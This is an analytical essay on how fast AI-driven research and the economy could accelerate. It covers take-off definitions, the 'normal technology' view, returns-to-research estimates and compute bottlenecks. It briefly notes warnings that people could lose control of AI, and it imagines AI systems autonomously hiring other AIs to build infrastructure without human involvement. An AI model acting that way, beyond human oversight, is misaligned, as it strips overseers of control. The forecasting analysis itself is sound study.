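Amodei wants developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can catch up. In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he says even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Such a delay would be another human constraint like those he listed in 2024, and forecasters could add it to their dates.

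### How fast a slow take-off would be

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano defines a slow take-off as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. As the research group AI Impacts quotes the definition, output should similarly double over eight years before it first doubles in two. AI Impacts contrasts this with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's terms, in which a slow take-off lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

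A slow take-off in Christiano's sense could produce almost a century of ordinary economic growth in fifteen years. Suppose the world economy doubled in eight years, then again in four, then two, then one. Annual growth would rise from about 9% to 100%, and after fifteen years output would be sixteen times as large. At a steady 3% a year, the same growth would take about 94 years.

Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* discusses an earlier model in which Davidson predicted that AI would go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. The post compares this sort of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

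Christiano, in *Arguments about fast takeoff*, says the disagreement is mostly about what happens before anyone builds powerful general AI. He expects weaker systems to have radically transformed the world by then. If he is right, economic growth would speed up years before the most dramatic changes. But growth could meet his definition of slow takeoff and then keep accelerating, so his argument supports a gradual approach to very fast change more than it supports a limit on the eventual speed.

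World output is also a crude guide to when a particular technology will arrive. If AI made half of everything people buy almost free and left the cost of the other half unchanged, the whole basket would cost about half as much, so output measured by that basket would roughly double. This would be true whether the cheaper half had become a hundred or a million times cheaper. Some technologies could therefore advance rapidly while the economy as a whole grew much less.

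In September 2026 Christiano warned publicly that people could very soon lose control of AI, with disastrous and irreversible results. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as a longstanding believer in a relatively gradual take-off and reports that he is joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team. In the remarks Semafor quotes, he discusses danger but does not forecast growth. He could still expect a gradual take-off, since one that lasts only a few years would leave little time to make AI safe.

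### What would count against the middle position

People who expect a large but limited speed-up disagree with those who expect an explosive one mainly about what happens after the first jump in AI progress, and about how much slow physical work can speed up. People who expect gradual change doubt that the jump would be large, or that its effects would spread quickly through research and the economy.

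At first, a fading loop and an accelerating one would look almost the same. But after an initial eightfold speed-up, the tenth doubling of software would take about 25 days if r stayed at 0.7 and about 8 days if it stayed at 1.2. A company that measured its software progress well could tell the two apart within about six months of full automation. If doublings kept getting shorter for a year or more without compute growing faster, that would be strong evidence against a fading loop.

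If AI companies handed nearly all their research to AI systems and progress stayed close to its old pace, the first jump this group expects would not have happened. Amodei's estimate would look wrong if, five years after powerful AI arrived, biologists were still making about one discovery as important as CRISPR each year. Christiano's would be wrong if world output doubled in a single year without first doubling over four years. If fusion plants and ageing treatments arrived early by as many years as new software did, physical and human limits would have mattered much less than this group expects.

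## The case for gradual change

The third group expects AI to change science and the economy at about the pace of earlier general-purpose technologies, which took decades. People can hold this view and still think that AI is very powerful and will keep improving. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set it out most fully in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too. They argue that most of the delay comes after the technology works, while people build products, test them and learn to use them. In their view, better AI would do little to shorten this stage.

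### Why better models take so long to matter

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from research to economic effect into four stages. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the product's spread through society, which may require firms to reorganise and governments to change laws.

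Innovation is slow wherever mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, surpassed every human player within hours. Self-driving cars also improve through a loop, in which better software allows more realistic driving, which supplies better data. But that loop took more than two decades, because safety limited how far each round could go beyond the last.

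Testing can also mislead developers. Epic, a medical software company, built a sepsis prediction tool that looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the tool depended partly on the diagnosis it was meant to provide.

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI systems will have to learn many jobs separately, because much of what organisations know is unwritten. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan says that learning from the internet is over and AI now has to learn by doing.

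Adoption takes time even when a product is free. A survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The models have improved a great deal in the two years since, so these figures are a poor guide to present use, but they show that many people can try a product without relying on it.

To show how slowly a technology can diffuse, Narayanan and Kapoor cite the economic historian Paul David's work on electricity. Nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric power had barely affected productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained them.

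Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because an AI system cannot remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. In a companion essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that this is why they wrote so little about recursive self-improvement. They add that disappointment with GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, is no reason to adopt their view, since they never predicted that AI would stop improving.

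How much this evidence should delay a forecast depends on whether the forecaster is predicting when a technology will first be developed or when it will be widely used. Electrification took forty years to raise productivity across industry. But a first commercial fusion plant needs only a few fusion companies to use AI well, and they might manage that while most of the economy is still reorganising. The evidence on adoption is therefore more useful for predicting when most patients will receive an ageing treatment than when a company will first develop one. The lessons from self-driving cars and sepsis apply to both dates, because even the first plant or treatment has to be safe.

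The comparison with electrification may also overstate the delay, since an electric motor could not help anyone redesign a factory. A capable AI system could plan the new layout, write the software and train the staff, and new firms could organise themselves around AI from the start. A sceptic of rapid change in Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* accepts that AI might find ways round existing bottlenecks, as Indian drug companies did in the 1990s when they invented much cheaper ways to make medicines. But those companies still needed years of trial and error and negotiation with regulators. Some institutions hardly change at all. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of failing to modernise it.

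### Self-improvement with losses

AI research might also speed up less than the other groups expect. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the number of AI papers doubles in under two years, but they doubt that ideas are improving at that rate. AI researchers have often crowded around popular approaches, and they neglected neural networks for decades. Johan Chu and James Evans studied more than a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. A flood of AI-written papers could make this worse.

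Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI systems doing AI research might overcome the problem, but in September 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. A year later, Chan and colleagues judged that the newest systems were probably approaching the level needed to trigger an explosion. That part of the case now looks weaker, although Narayanan and Kapoor do not rely on it.

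Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, relies on it much more. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he says a runaway loop must meet three conditions: it is closed, so that models can keep improving themselves; each model produces a bigger improvement than the last; and the loop keeps running without losing efficiency. Lambert agrees that AI has become central to building AI, and he expects a year or more of rapid progress at the leading companies. But he thinks friction will undermine all three conditions, and that people looking back will see progress as "more linear than exponential".

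The first friction is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. AI agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's average error in predicting text. A leading model has to be good at many things at once, and a change that helps one can damage another. Lambert says more than 90% of the challenge in the later stages of training is getting the last 1% to 3% of performance. During his doctorate, people were very excited about software that would design AI models automatically, but it never changed his job. He expects language models to do more than that software did, but not to replace the best researchers soon.

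The second friction is that each extra AI agent adds less. A researcher gains a lot from directing three or four agents, and some people can make use of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Lambert argues that having AI manage the agents would not fully solve this, because similar models tend to produce similar ideas.

He illustrates the limit with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a share *p* of some work can be split among *n* workers and the rest cannot be sped up, then:

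speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/n)

Suppose AI agents can split 95% of the research among themselves and people have to do the other 5% at their usual pace. Ten agents make the whole job about seven times faster and a thousand make it nearly twenty times faster, but no number of agents can make it more than twenty times faster.

A twentyfold speed-up would still be enormous. For this rule alone to keep the speed-up below twofold, people would have to keep doing at least half of the work. Davidson and Houlden's estimate of an eightfold initial speed-up also already allows for steep losses from parallel work. Lambert's second friction is therefore a good reason to expect a limit, but it doesn't show that the limit is low. To show that, he needs the first friction, especially his claim that intuition and the ability to manage complexity will remain scarce human skills.

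The third friction, which Lambert considers small, is politics within companies. People will decide how to spend billions of dollars' worth of compute, and he doubts they will hand it all to AI systems to run experiments from start to finish.

Lambert's forecast of near-linear progress is hard to test because he doesn't name a measure. In chess, each gain of 400 rating points multiplies a player's expected odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating means exponential growth in the odds. Amodei's claim that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026 would count against Lambert's forecast if independent measurements confirmed it.

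### Science as a self-improving system

François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, made a broader argument in a 2017 essay. Yudkowsky quoted and answered it passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Chollet described the AI of the time as extremely specialised, able to play Go or sort images. That is no longer true of leading systems, but his main argument does not depend on it.

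Chollet held that intelligence depends on its surroundings, because a brain is one part of a larger system that includes a body, other people, and tools such as books and computers. A clever person who grew up alone in the jungle would not invent much. Chollet concluded that a smarter AI would soon run into limits set by the world around it.

He also argued that science has long been improving itself, because discoveries lead to better instruments and methods, which lead to more discoveries. Yet he saw no sign of an explosion. In his view, physics advanced about as much between 1900 and 1950 as between 1950 and 2000, although far more people worked on it in the later period. As knowledge grows, each researcher spends longer in training and masters a narrower field.

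Yudkowsky replied that chimpanzees live in the same world as people and have not built rockets, so a better brain must make a big difference. He also pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go in three days and surpassed everything people had learned about the game. But Go has exact rules, and a computer can play millions of games cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor use its successor, AlphaZero, to argue that such rapid learning does not carry over to work in which experiments are slow and mistakes have serious consequences.

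Yudkowsky broadly accepted that recent science has progressed linearly, though he blamed bureaucracy. Even if Chollet was right about the cause, past linear progress doesn't imply that AI would leave the pace unchanged. Suppose scientific output rises by the same amount each time total effort doubles. With human effort growing at 4% a year, the figure MacAskill and Moorhouse use, progress is linear. If AI then made total effort grow fivefold a year, as in their conservative scenario, progress would still be linear but about forty times as fast. Chollet's argument therefore requires that something other than thinking hold science back, such as experiments that take a fixed time.

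Chollet has since repeated much of this argument. In an interview published as the AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, he agrees that recursive self-improvement is real and can speed up problem-solving, but he still expects no explosion, because improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. The title of his essay has softened, however, from "impossibility" in MIRI's reply to "implausibility" in the Lifeboat Foundation's repost, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. An automated summary of a later interview, on the site Summify, describes his new lab as prioritising recursive self-improvement and trying to take people out of the loop. If the summary is accurate, he now wants to build a self-improving system, though he could still expect it to meet bottlenecks.

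### How often technologies jump

One way to test these arguments is to look at the history of other technologies. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), Katja Grace and colleagues looked for technologies that had suddenly leapt ahead of their trend. They collected likely examples from their own knowledge, online searches and other people's suggestions, then found a measure of progress for each, such as the height of the tallest building.

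The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a metric stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. That increase of 200 would have taken a hundred years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is worth 95 years. They called a jump large if it was worth at least a hundred years, and robust if it was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

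| | Jumps of more than ten years | Large jumps | Large and robust jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 12 |
| Jumps found | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Separate events that caused them | 63 | 29 | 10 |

The ten events in the last column include the first great Egyptian pyramid, the first two working telegraph cables across the Atlantic, nuclear weapons, and a superconductor discovered in 1987. Some famous inventions, such as penicillin, are missing. In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), Grace reports that penicillin caused no jump in the trend of American syphilis deaths, partly because an earlier drug already worked about as well. The team found no jump of even ten years in either of the two AI trends it studied, chess ratings and image recognition accuracy. Both records end before the recent progress in language models.

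The team looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats its figures, including the rate of 12 trends in 38 (about a third), as a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a LessWrong post, uses a separate list of 50 technologies and estimates that about four would show a large, robust jump, though it says even this might be too many. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* puts the default chance of a particular jump quite low. It finds the arguments that AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people can) would be an exception "uncompelling, but not decisively so".

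But an intelligence explosion doesn't require a jump, so changes in the rate of progress are more relevant than leaps above the trend. Grace noticed a relatively sharp change of pace in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. Around the 1940s, growth in the brightness of the most intense artificial light rose from about 0.5% a year to an average of 90% a year over the next 65 years, which cut the doubling time from about 140 years to 13 months. This is hard to reconcile with a general rule that technologies keep improving at their old pace, although the faster progress in lighting did not bring a comparable speed-up across all technology.

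Grace's account of the first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919, shows how steady progress can have a sudden effect. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but they could not compete with ships on the route until they could fly about 1,600 miles. Once they could, they were about four times as fast as ships. Anyone who had followed the range and speed of aircraft could have seen the change coming. Automated AI research might have a similar threshold if the work left to people held back progress until AI could do nearly all of the research.

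The *Great Eastern*, a giant British steamship of the 1850s, shows the risk of extrapolating curves that point to infinity. The ship was about 400 years ahead of the earlier trend in ship size if that trend was linear or exponential. But the Royal Navy's largest ships had been growing along a steeper curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of it. The ship lost money for years, and by many measures nobody built a larger one for about forty years.

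### Economic growth has sped up before

The history of the whole economy better supports the idea of an explosion. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer compared estimates of world population going back a million years and found that, for most of history, larger populations grew faster. His explanation was that more people have more ideas, which everyone can use, and the better technology that results supports more people, who have still more ideas.

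In 2008 Robin Hanson described the same history as a series of growth rates. By his rough figures, the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years in the hunter-gatherer era, about every 900 years after farming spread, and about every 15 years in the industrial era. The move to industry made growth about 60 times faster, and the earlier move to farming had sped it up even more. Another 60-fold speedup would cut the doubling time to about three months.

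Two transitions are a very small sample, and much of the data on early populations is guesswork. Farming spread over thousands of years and industry over generations, both far longer than an AI company's planning horizon. Kremer's pattern also has not held since the 1960s, when world population growth peaked. Growth has slowed since then as people in richer countries chose to have fewer children.

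The two records suggest different conclusions because they measure different things. AI Impacts looked for sudden leaps in individual technologies, while Kremer and Hanson looked at overall growth, which can speed up greatly without a leap in any one technology. A forecaster has to decide which record is the better guide to AI. If AI remains a tool that people use to invent things, it resembles the technologies AI Impacts studied. But it could restore the feedback Kremer described if it replaces the inventors, because extra wealth would buy more chips, which would run more AI researchers.

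People who expect an explosion say AI is different because no earlier technology could do the work of its own inventors. Vinding (2020) answers in *When Machines Improve Machines* that machines have long done part of that work. Engineers in almost every field depend on design software for calculations that no person could do. He also cites the writer Ramez Naam, who describes the chip maker Intel as a "superintelligence" that already improves itself. All this has produced continued growth but no explosion.

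Vinding is right that self-improving AI differs from older feedback loops in degree, but the degree matters a lot. By Amdahl's law, automating 99% of a job could make it a hundred times faster. In older loops such as chip design, Chan and colleagues noted, engineers still did most of the work. We can learn from the past what happens when machines do part of the inventing, but there is no past case in which they did nearly all of it.

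The sceptic writing in Technologik accepts much of this, and thinks "inventing the inventors" might bring very high economic growth, though probably not an ever-accelerating take-off in the wider economy this decade. If someone asked an AI system to invent and mass-produce a cure for Alzheimer's disease, it might hire other AI systems to build a data centre, mine the copper and construct a fusion reactor to power the mines, with no human customers until the end. The systems would still need permits and grid connections, and the drug would still have to work in people.

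Narayanan and Kapoor admit that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong. A forecaster who gives their view a 50% chance would therefore do better to make one forecast that assumes the view is right and another that assumes it is wrong, rather than a single forecast with half as much speed-up.

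## Whether AI research yields enough to feed itself

The three groups disagree first about whether AI researchers would multiply faster than improvements get harder to find. Economists who have studied many other technologies find that in almost all of them, the same amount of progress takes more and more work.

Computer chips are the standard example. Since the early 1970s, the number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculate in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that keeping up this pace had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

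The 2017 working version of "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" adds up the research spending of about 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers, then divides it by the wages of highly educated workers to get the number of researchers the money could hire. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while transistor counts kept growing at about 35% a year. Growth per researcher therefore fell by 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years. The increase in researchers depends on which spending is included, but even the most cautious count gives an eightfold rise.

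Bloom and colleagues found similar declines for crop yields and heart disease. Across the whole American economy, growth per researcher has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s. There are a few exceptions, such as cancer research, where the years of life saved per publication rose until the mid-1980s and then fell.

These findings don't rule out a loop that keeps accelerating. Over the 43 years to 2014, transistor counts doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled only a little more than four times. Each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of the transistor count, so r, the returns to research effort, was about 5. The same method gives an r of about 0.3 for the American economy. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but if each doubling of output had also doubled the number of researchers, progress would have accelerated in chips and faded in the wider economy.

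### The growth equation

The threshold of 1 comes from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to describe the productivity of a whole economy. Chan and colleagues apply it to AI software:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

- *A* is the quality of the software. When *A* doubles, the same chips can do twice as much useful work.
- *dA/dt* is the speed at which *A* rises.
- *E* is research effort, such as the number of researchers at work.
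- *λ* (lambda) is the gain from adding researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only about 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate one another's work.
- *β* (beta) is how quickly improvements get harder to find as the software gets better.

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, which is easier to think about:

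growth rate = E^λ ÷ A^β

Suppose β and λ are both 1. Each time the software doubles in quality, the same researchers improve it at half the previous percentage rate, so a company has to double its staff to keep the rate steady. With λ still at 1, the company has to quadruple its staff if β is 2, but needs only about 1.4 times as many people if β is 0.5.

Full automation changes the equation because the software now supplies the researchers. As in Eth and Davidson's toy model, effort then rises in proportion to quality, so E = kA, where *k* is a constant that depends on the number of chips. Putting kA in place of E gives:

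growth rate = (kA)^λ ÷ A^β = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

Since k^λ stays the same, whether growth speeds up or slows down depends on the exponent λ − β. As the software improves, its growth rate rises if λ is larger than β, falls if λ is smaller, and stays constant if the two are equal. The ratio r = λ/β is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, so the threshold for acceleration is r = 1. While people still do part of the work, better software adds proportionally less to total effort, so acceleration without outside help needs a higher r.

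The step E = kA is safest when *A* measures how efficiently an AI system runs. Most of the data instead measure training efficiency, and improving that mainly lets companies build more capable systems. Chan and colleagues have to assume that a system trained with twice the effective compute does the work of twice as many researchers, which they call potentially questionable.

Papers use the letter r for two different quantities. Here it always means the ratio λ/β. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord uses it for the whole exponent on *A* in the equation for dA/dt, which is 1 + λ − β. Both quantities have a threshold at 1, and they are nearly equal when β is close to 1, but otherwise they can be far apart. One set of estimates for the American economy has a λ of 1.33 and a β of 5.42, which makes the ratio about 0.25 and Ord's exponent about −3.1.

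### What the data give for r

Nobody has observed a fully automated AI company, so researchers estimate r from research done by people. If effort and quality have both grown at steady rates for a long time, r is the growth rate of quality divided by the growth rate of effort.

The estimates that Chan and colleagues use come from 2025 work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Ho and Whitfill studied computer vision, in which software interprets images; reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error; and language models. They used estimates of how quickly training had become more efficient to measure quality, and the number of people publishing papers in each field to measure effort.

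The central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, and the highest was for language models. The 90% interval for language models was 1.07 to 3.21, so its lower end was just above the threshold of 1. The intervals for the other two fields were 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so r could easily be below 1 in both.

Ho and Whitfill also tried a different measure of effort for language models. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, OpenAI's compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Based on OpenAI's spending, they gave compute about two-thirds of the weight, so total research input grew about 3.2-fold a year. Training efficiency grew about threefold a year, which puts the estimated r just under 1. Changing the measure of effort thus moved the estimate for language models from well above the threshold to slightly below it.

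Their statistical method comes from Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, which covers more fields:

| Field | What improved | Central estimate of r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| American economy | Output from the same labour and capital | 0.25 | Standard error 0.06 |
| Computer chess | Compute needed for the same strength of play | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | Solving speed | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
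| Computer vision | Compute needed for training | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | Amount of practice needed | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (checking whether logical conditions can all hold) | Solving speed | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

The ranges in the last four rows are 90% intervals. Each of those estimates relies on a single figure for progress, such as training efficiency in computer vision doubling every nine months from 2012 to 2022. One figure is not enough to determine both λ and β, so Erdil and colleagues began with a wide spread of possible values, giving r a 90% chance of lying between about 0.03 and 38. They then gave more weight to the values that fitted the observed progress. This narrowed the range considerably, but they cannot check whether the equation itself is right from a single figure.

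The chess data are much better. Stockfish is a free chess program that volunteers have improved for many years, and its developers estimate its playing strength after each update. Erdil and colleagues converted 255 of these estimates into the extra compute that would have produced the same improvement. They measured effort by the number of tests the project ran each day on proposed changes. The data were detailed enough to estimate λ and β separately, at about 0.39 and 0.48.

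Chess also shows how badly the simple method can go wrong. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, so dividing one by the other gives an r of 2.4. The full analysis gives 0.83, which is about a third as large and below the threshold. The simple method works only if both growth rates have become steady, and in chess they hadn't. For example, progress jumped in 2020 when the developers added a small neural network to judge positions.

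This is a reason to be careful with the estimates for AI. In computer vision, the simple method gives 1.45 and the more elaborate one gives 1.44. The true value might be close to 1.44, but the agreement is poor evidence for it, because with only one figure for progress, the elaborate method has little chance to correct the kind of error that detailed data exposed in chess.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the 2024 results, puts most weight on chess for this reason. It describes an r above 1 for software as very plausible but does not treat the data as strong evidence that software alone could produce runaway growth.

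Sceptics should not rely too heavily on the low figure for the American economy either. When Erdil and colleagues reanalysed the data that Bloom and colleagues had used, they could not rule out, by the usual statistical standard, that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. The data may leave out the research that mattered, so this result doesn't show that research is useless. If they do leave it out, a forecaster can learn very little from an r of 0.25.

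Taken at face value, the chess estimate gives about a one-in-eight chance that r is above 1, while the computer vision estimate gives more than three in four. Choosing between them partly means weighing the better data for chess against computer vision's greater similarity to modern AI. A forecaster who accepted either figure without reservation would be overconfident.

### Tenfold speed in seventeen months

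To see how fast the loop could run, Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for their three fields. This gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so r is about 1.39. They assume full automation, no other bottlenecks and constant parameter values.

The growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), where λ − β is 0.39. Each time software quality doubles, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. The calculation starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double training efficiency. The second doubling then takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6 months, and so on.

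For progress to become ten times faster, the growth rate has to be multiplied by 1.31 about eight and a half times. They round this up to nine doublings and add up the times:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The same calculation has to break down eventually. As the number of doublings grows, the total time approaches 4.5 ÷ 0.24, or about 19 months. The equation therefore has a finite-time singularity, with infinitely many doublings completed less than two months after progress reaches ten times its old speed. By the twentieth doubling, the software would be a million times better and would double again in less than a day. But training a leading model can take three months or more, and the third doubling would already have to take less than that, so the assumption of no other bottlenecks is doubtful by then.

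The equation could still describe the first few doublings well, but whether it leads to a singularity depends on its exact form. In the example, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 1.31. Suppose each doubling instead added a fixed amount, equal to 31% of the original rate. After three doublings, progress would be 1.9 times as fast as at the start under this second rule and 2.3 times as fast under the first, so data from the first few doublings would barely distinguish them. After nine, it would be nearly four times as fast under the second rule and eleven times as fast under the first. Progress under the second rule would keep speeding up but never become infinite, because the doubling times shrink too slowly for their sum to be finite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* includes an equation of this kind, in which the growth rate is the logarithm of *A*.

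A lower r changes the outcome far more. Swapping the two exponents, so that λ is 1.01 and β is 1.40, gives an r of 0.72. The widest of Ho and Whitfill's intervals easily includes this value. Each doubling then takes about 31% longer than the one before:

| Doubling of software | Time it takes if r is 1.39 | Time since automation | Time it takes if r is 0.72 | Time since automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
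| 1st | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 2nd | 3.4 months | 7.9 months | 5.9 months | 10.4 months |
| 3rd | 2.6 months | 10.6 months | 7.7 months | 18 months |
| 5th | 1.5 months | 14 months | 13 months | 3.5 years |
| 7th | 0.9 months | 16 months | 23 months | 6.8 years |
| 9th | 0.5 months | 17 months | 39 months | 12.5 years |

After 17 months, the software would be about 500 times better with the higher r and about seven times better with the lower r. If it kept doubling every 4.5 months, it would be about 14 times better.

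Even a reliable estimate of r would not tell us how fast the loop runs. The loop's direction depends on the ratio of λ to β, but its speed depends on the difference between them, and most of the data cannot separate λ from β. When effort and quality grow together, a high λ with a high β fits about as well as a low λ with a low β. In the data on the American economy, the two series move together so closely that 66 years of observations count as only about three for this purpose.

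The λ of 1.40 in the example looks too high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, and Ho and Whitfill themselves consider values above 1 unrealistic. If r stayed at 1.39 but λ were 1, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. If λ were 0.3, the median that Davidson and Houlden use for returns to parallel labour, it would take about six years and require forty doublings, a trillionfold improvement that may be more than software allows.

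The starting pace matters too. Eth and Davidson cite an earlier Epoch AI estimate that training efficiency for language models doubled about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. Starting from that pace would stretch the 17 months to about 30. But the example leaves out the jump in speed that many people expect when a huge AI workforce takes over the research. An eightfold jump would cut the 17 months to about two and the six years to nine months.

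The 17-month figure is useful for illustrating how compounding works but not as a forecast, because reasonable changes to the inputs can shorten it to a couple of months, lengthen it to several years, or remove the acceleration altogether.

### What could bias the estimates

Existing estimates of r may be too high because compute was growing rapidly during the years they cover. Some software improvements work well only at large scale. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, brings relatively small gains unless a company trains with a lot of compute. Part of the progress attributed to research may therefore have come from growth in compute. If so, r would be lower than the historical data suggest when the stock of chips is fixed.

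The estimates might also be too low, because most of them leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as further training on particular skills and better programs for using tools. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which a single technique of this kind often helped as much as training with five times the compute, a little over two doublings. The training efficiency of language models doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, or about sixteen times in all, so counting one such technique would raise r by about a seventh. Counting several that built on one another could raise it much more.

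The count of researchers could push the estimate either way. It covers people who publish papers on language models, but other researchers improve these models too. For example, many language models use residual connections, which let information skip some of a network's layers, an idea that owes a lot to computer vision research. If the number of uncounted researchers grew more slowly than the number counted, total research effort grew more slowly than the estimate assumes, and the true r is higher. Ho and Whitfill think this may be true of academic researchers, whose numbers and compute have probably grown more slowly than those of AI companies. If the uncounted groups grew faster, the true r is lower.

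A broader problem is that the equation includes the number of researchers but not their intelligence, which an intelligence explosion is supposed to increase. Ord calls the usual model a "labour explosion" and treats it as a rough lower bound, since AI systems could also choose to make their successors more intelligent whenever that helped more. Chan and colleagues note that even a very large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. Ho and Whitfill agree that returns to intelligence could be very high, but note that intelligence may have grown much more slowly than training efficiency. Measuring progress by intelligence could therefore lower r, though nobody has a unit of intelligence that would settle the matter.

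The equation may also fail outside the conditions in which economists have tested it. Their data mostly come from economies where the number of researchers and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, but automation could multiply research effort many times over within a few years. The equation puts no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so it implies that an infinite number of them would make infinite progress immediately. In reality, they would have to wait for some results before they knew what to try next.

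All these estimates also leave out the chance that a shortage of compute for experiments would hold back a growing AI workforce. Ho and Whitfill calculate that such a shortage could cut the effective r by about two-thirds.

More statistical analysis of the same data would do little to fix these problems, so Ho and Whitfill ask for experiments. One would retrain models with old and new algorithms on old and new data, to measure how much of the progress in software came from better data. If most of it did, an AI company might not be able to repeat that progress just by adding automated researchers. Another would randomly assign research teams different amounts of compute and compare how many useful improvements they found. A third would test whether improvements found in small training runs still work in large ones.

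Such experiments are limited because only a few companies could afford to test an improvement in the largest training runs, and an experiment with human researchers might reveal little about a workforce of millions of AI systems. But even a modest result could narrow the range more than another estimate based on published papers. Chan and colleagues also want governments to consider making AI companies report how they divide their research spending between people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. With those figures, economists could directly measure research effort in AI instead of inferring it from the number of people who write papers.

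## What could slow or stop the loop

Even with r above 1, progress accelerates only if nothing else runs short. The simple growth equation assumes that a larger AI workforce always has enough chips to test its ideas, that each improvement goes into use immediately, that AI can do every part of the research, and that nobody deliberately slows the process. If one of these assumptions fails, the acceleration might end or only take longer.

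### Too few chips for experiments

AI researchers test most ideas by training models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and experiments took the other 90%, counting as experiments any training that did not feed directly into a public product. If the number of researchers grew a thousandfold while the stock of chips stayed the same, each would have a thousandth as much compute for experiments.

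How much this matters depends on whether better thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If researchers' wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, companies that are free to adjust will use about σ% more compute per researcher. Researchers and compute are substitutes when σ is above 1, so enough researchers can make up for any shortage of chips. Below 1, they are complements, and adding researchers eventually stops helping.

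Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine research compute *K* and researchers *L* into a single measure of research effort:

effort = (γK^s + (1−γ)L^s)^(1/s), where s = (σ−1)/σ

Here γ is the weight on compute. The table below uses this formula for a company that starts with equal weights on compute and researchers, then adds AI researchers but no chips. The table leaves out the losses from duplicated work.

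| σ | Effort with 1,000 times as many researchers | Effort with unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No gain | No gain |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.89 | 16 times | About 300 times |
| 1 | 32 times | No limit |
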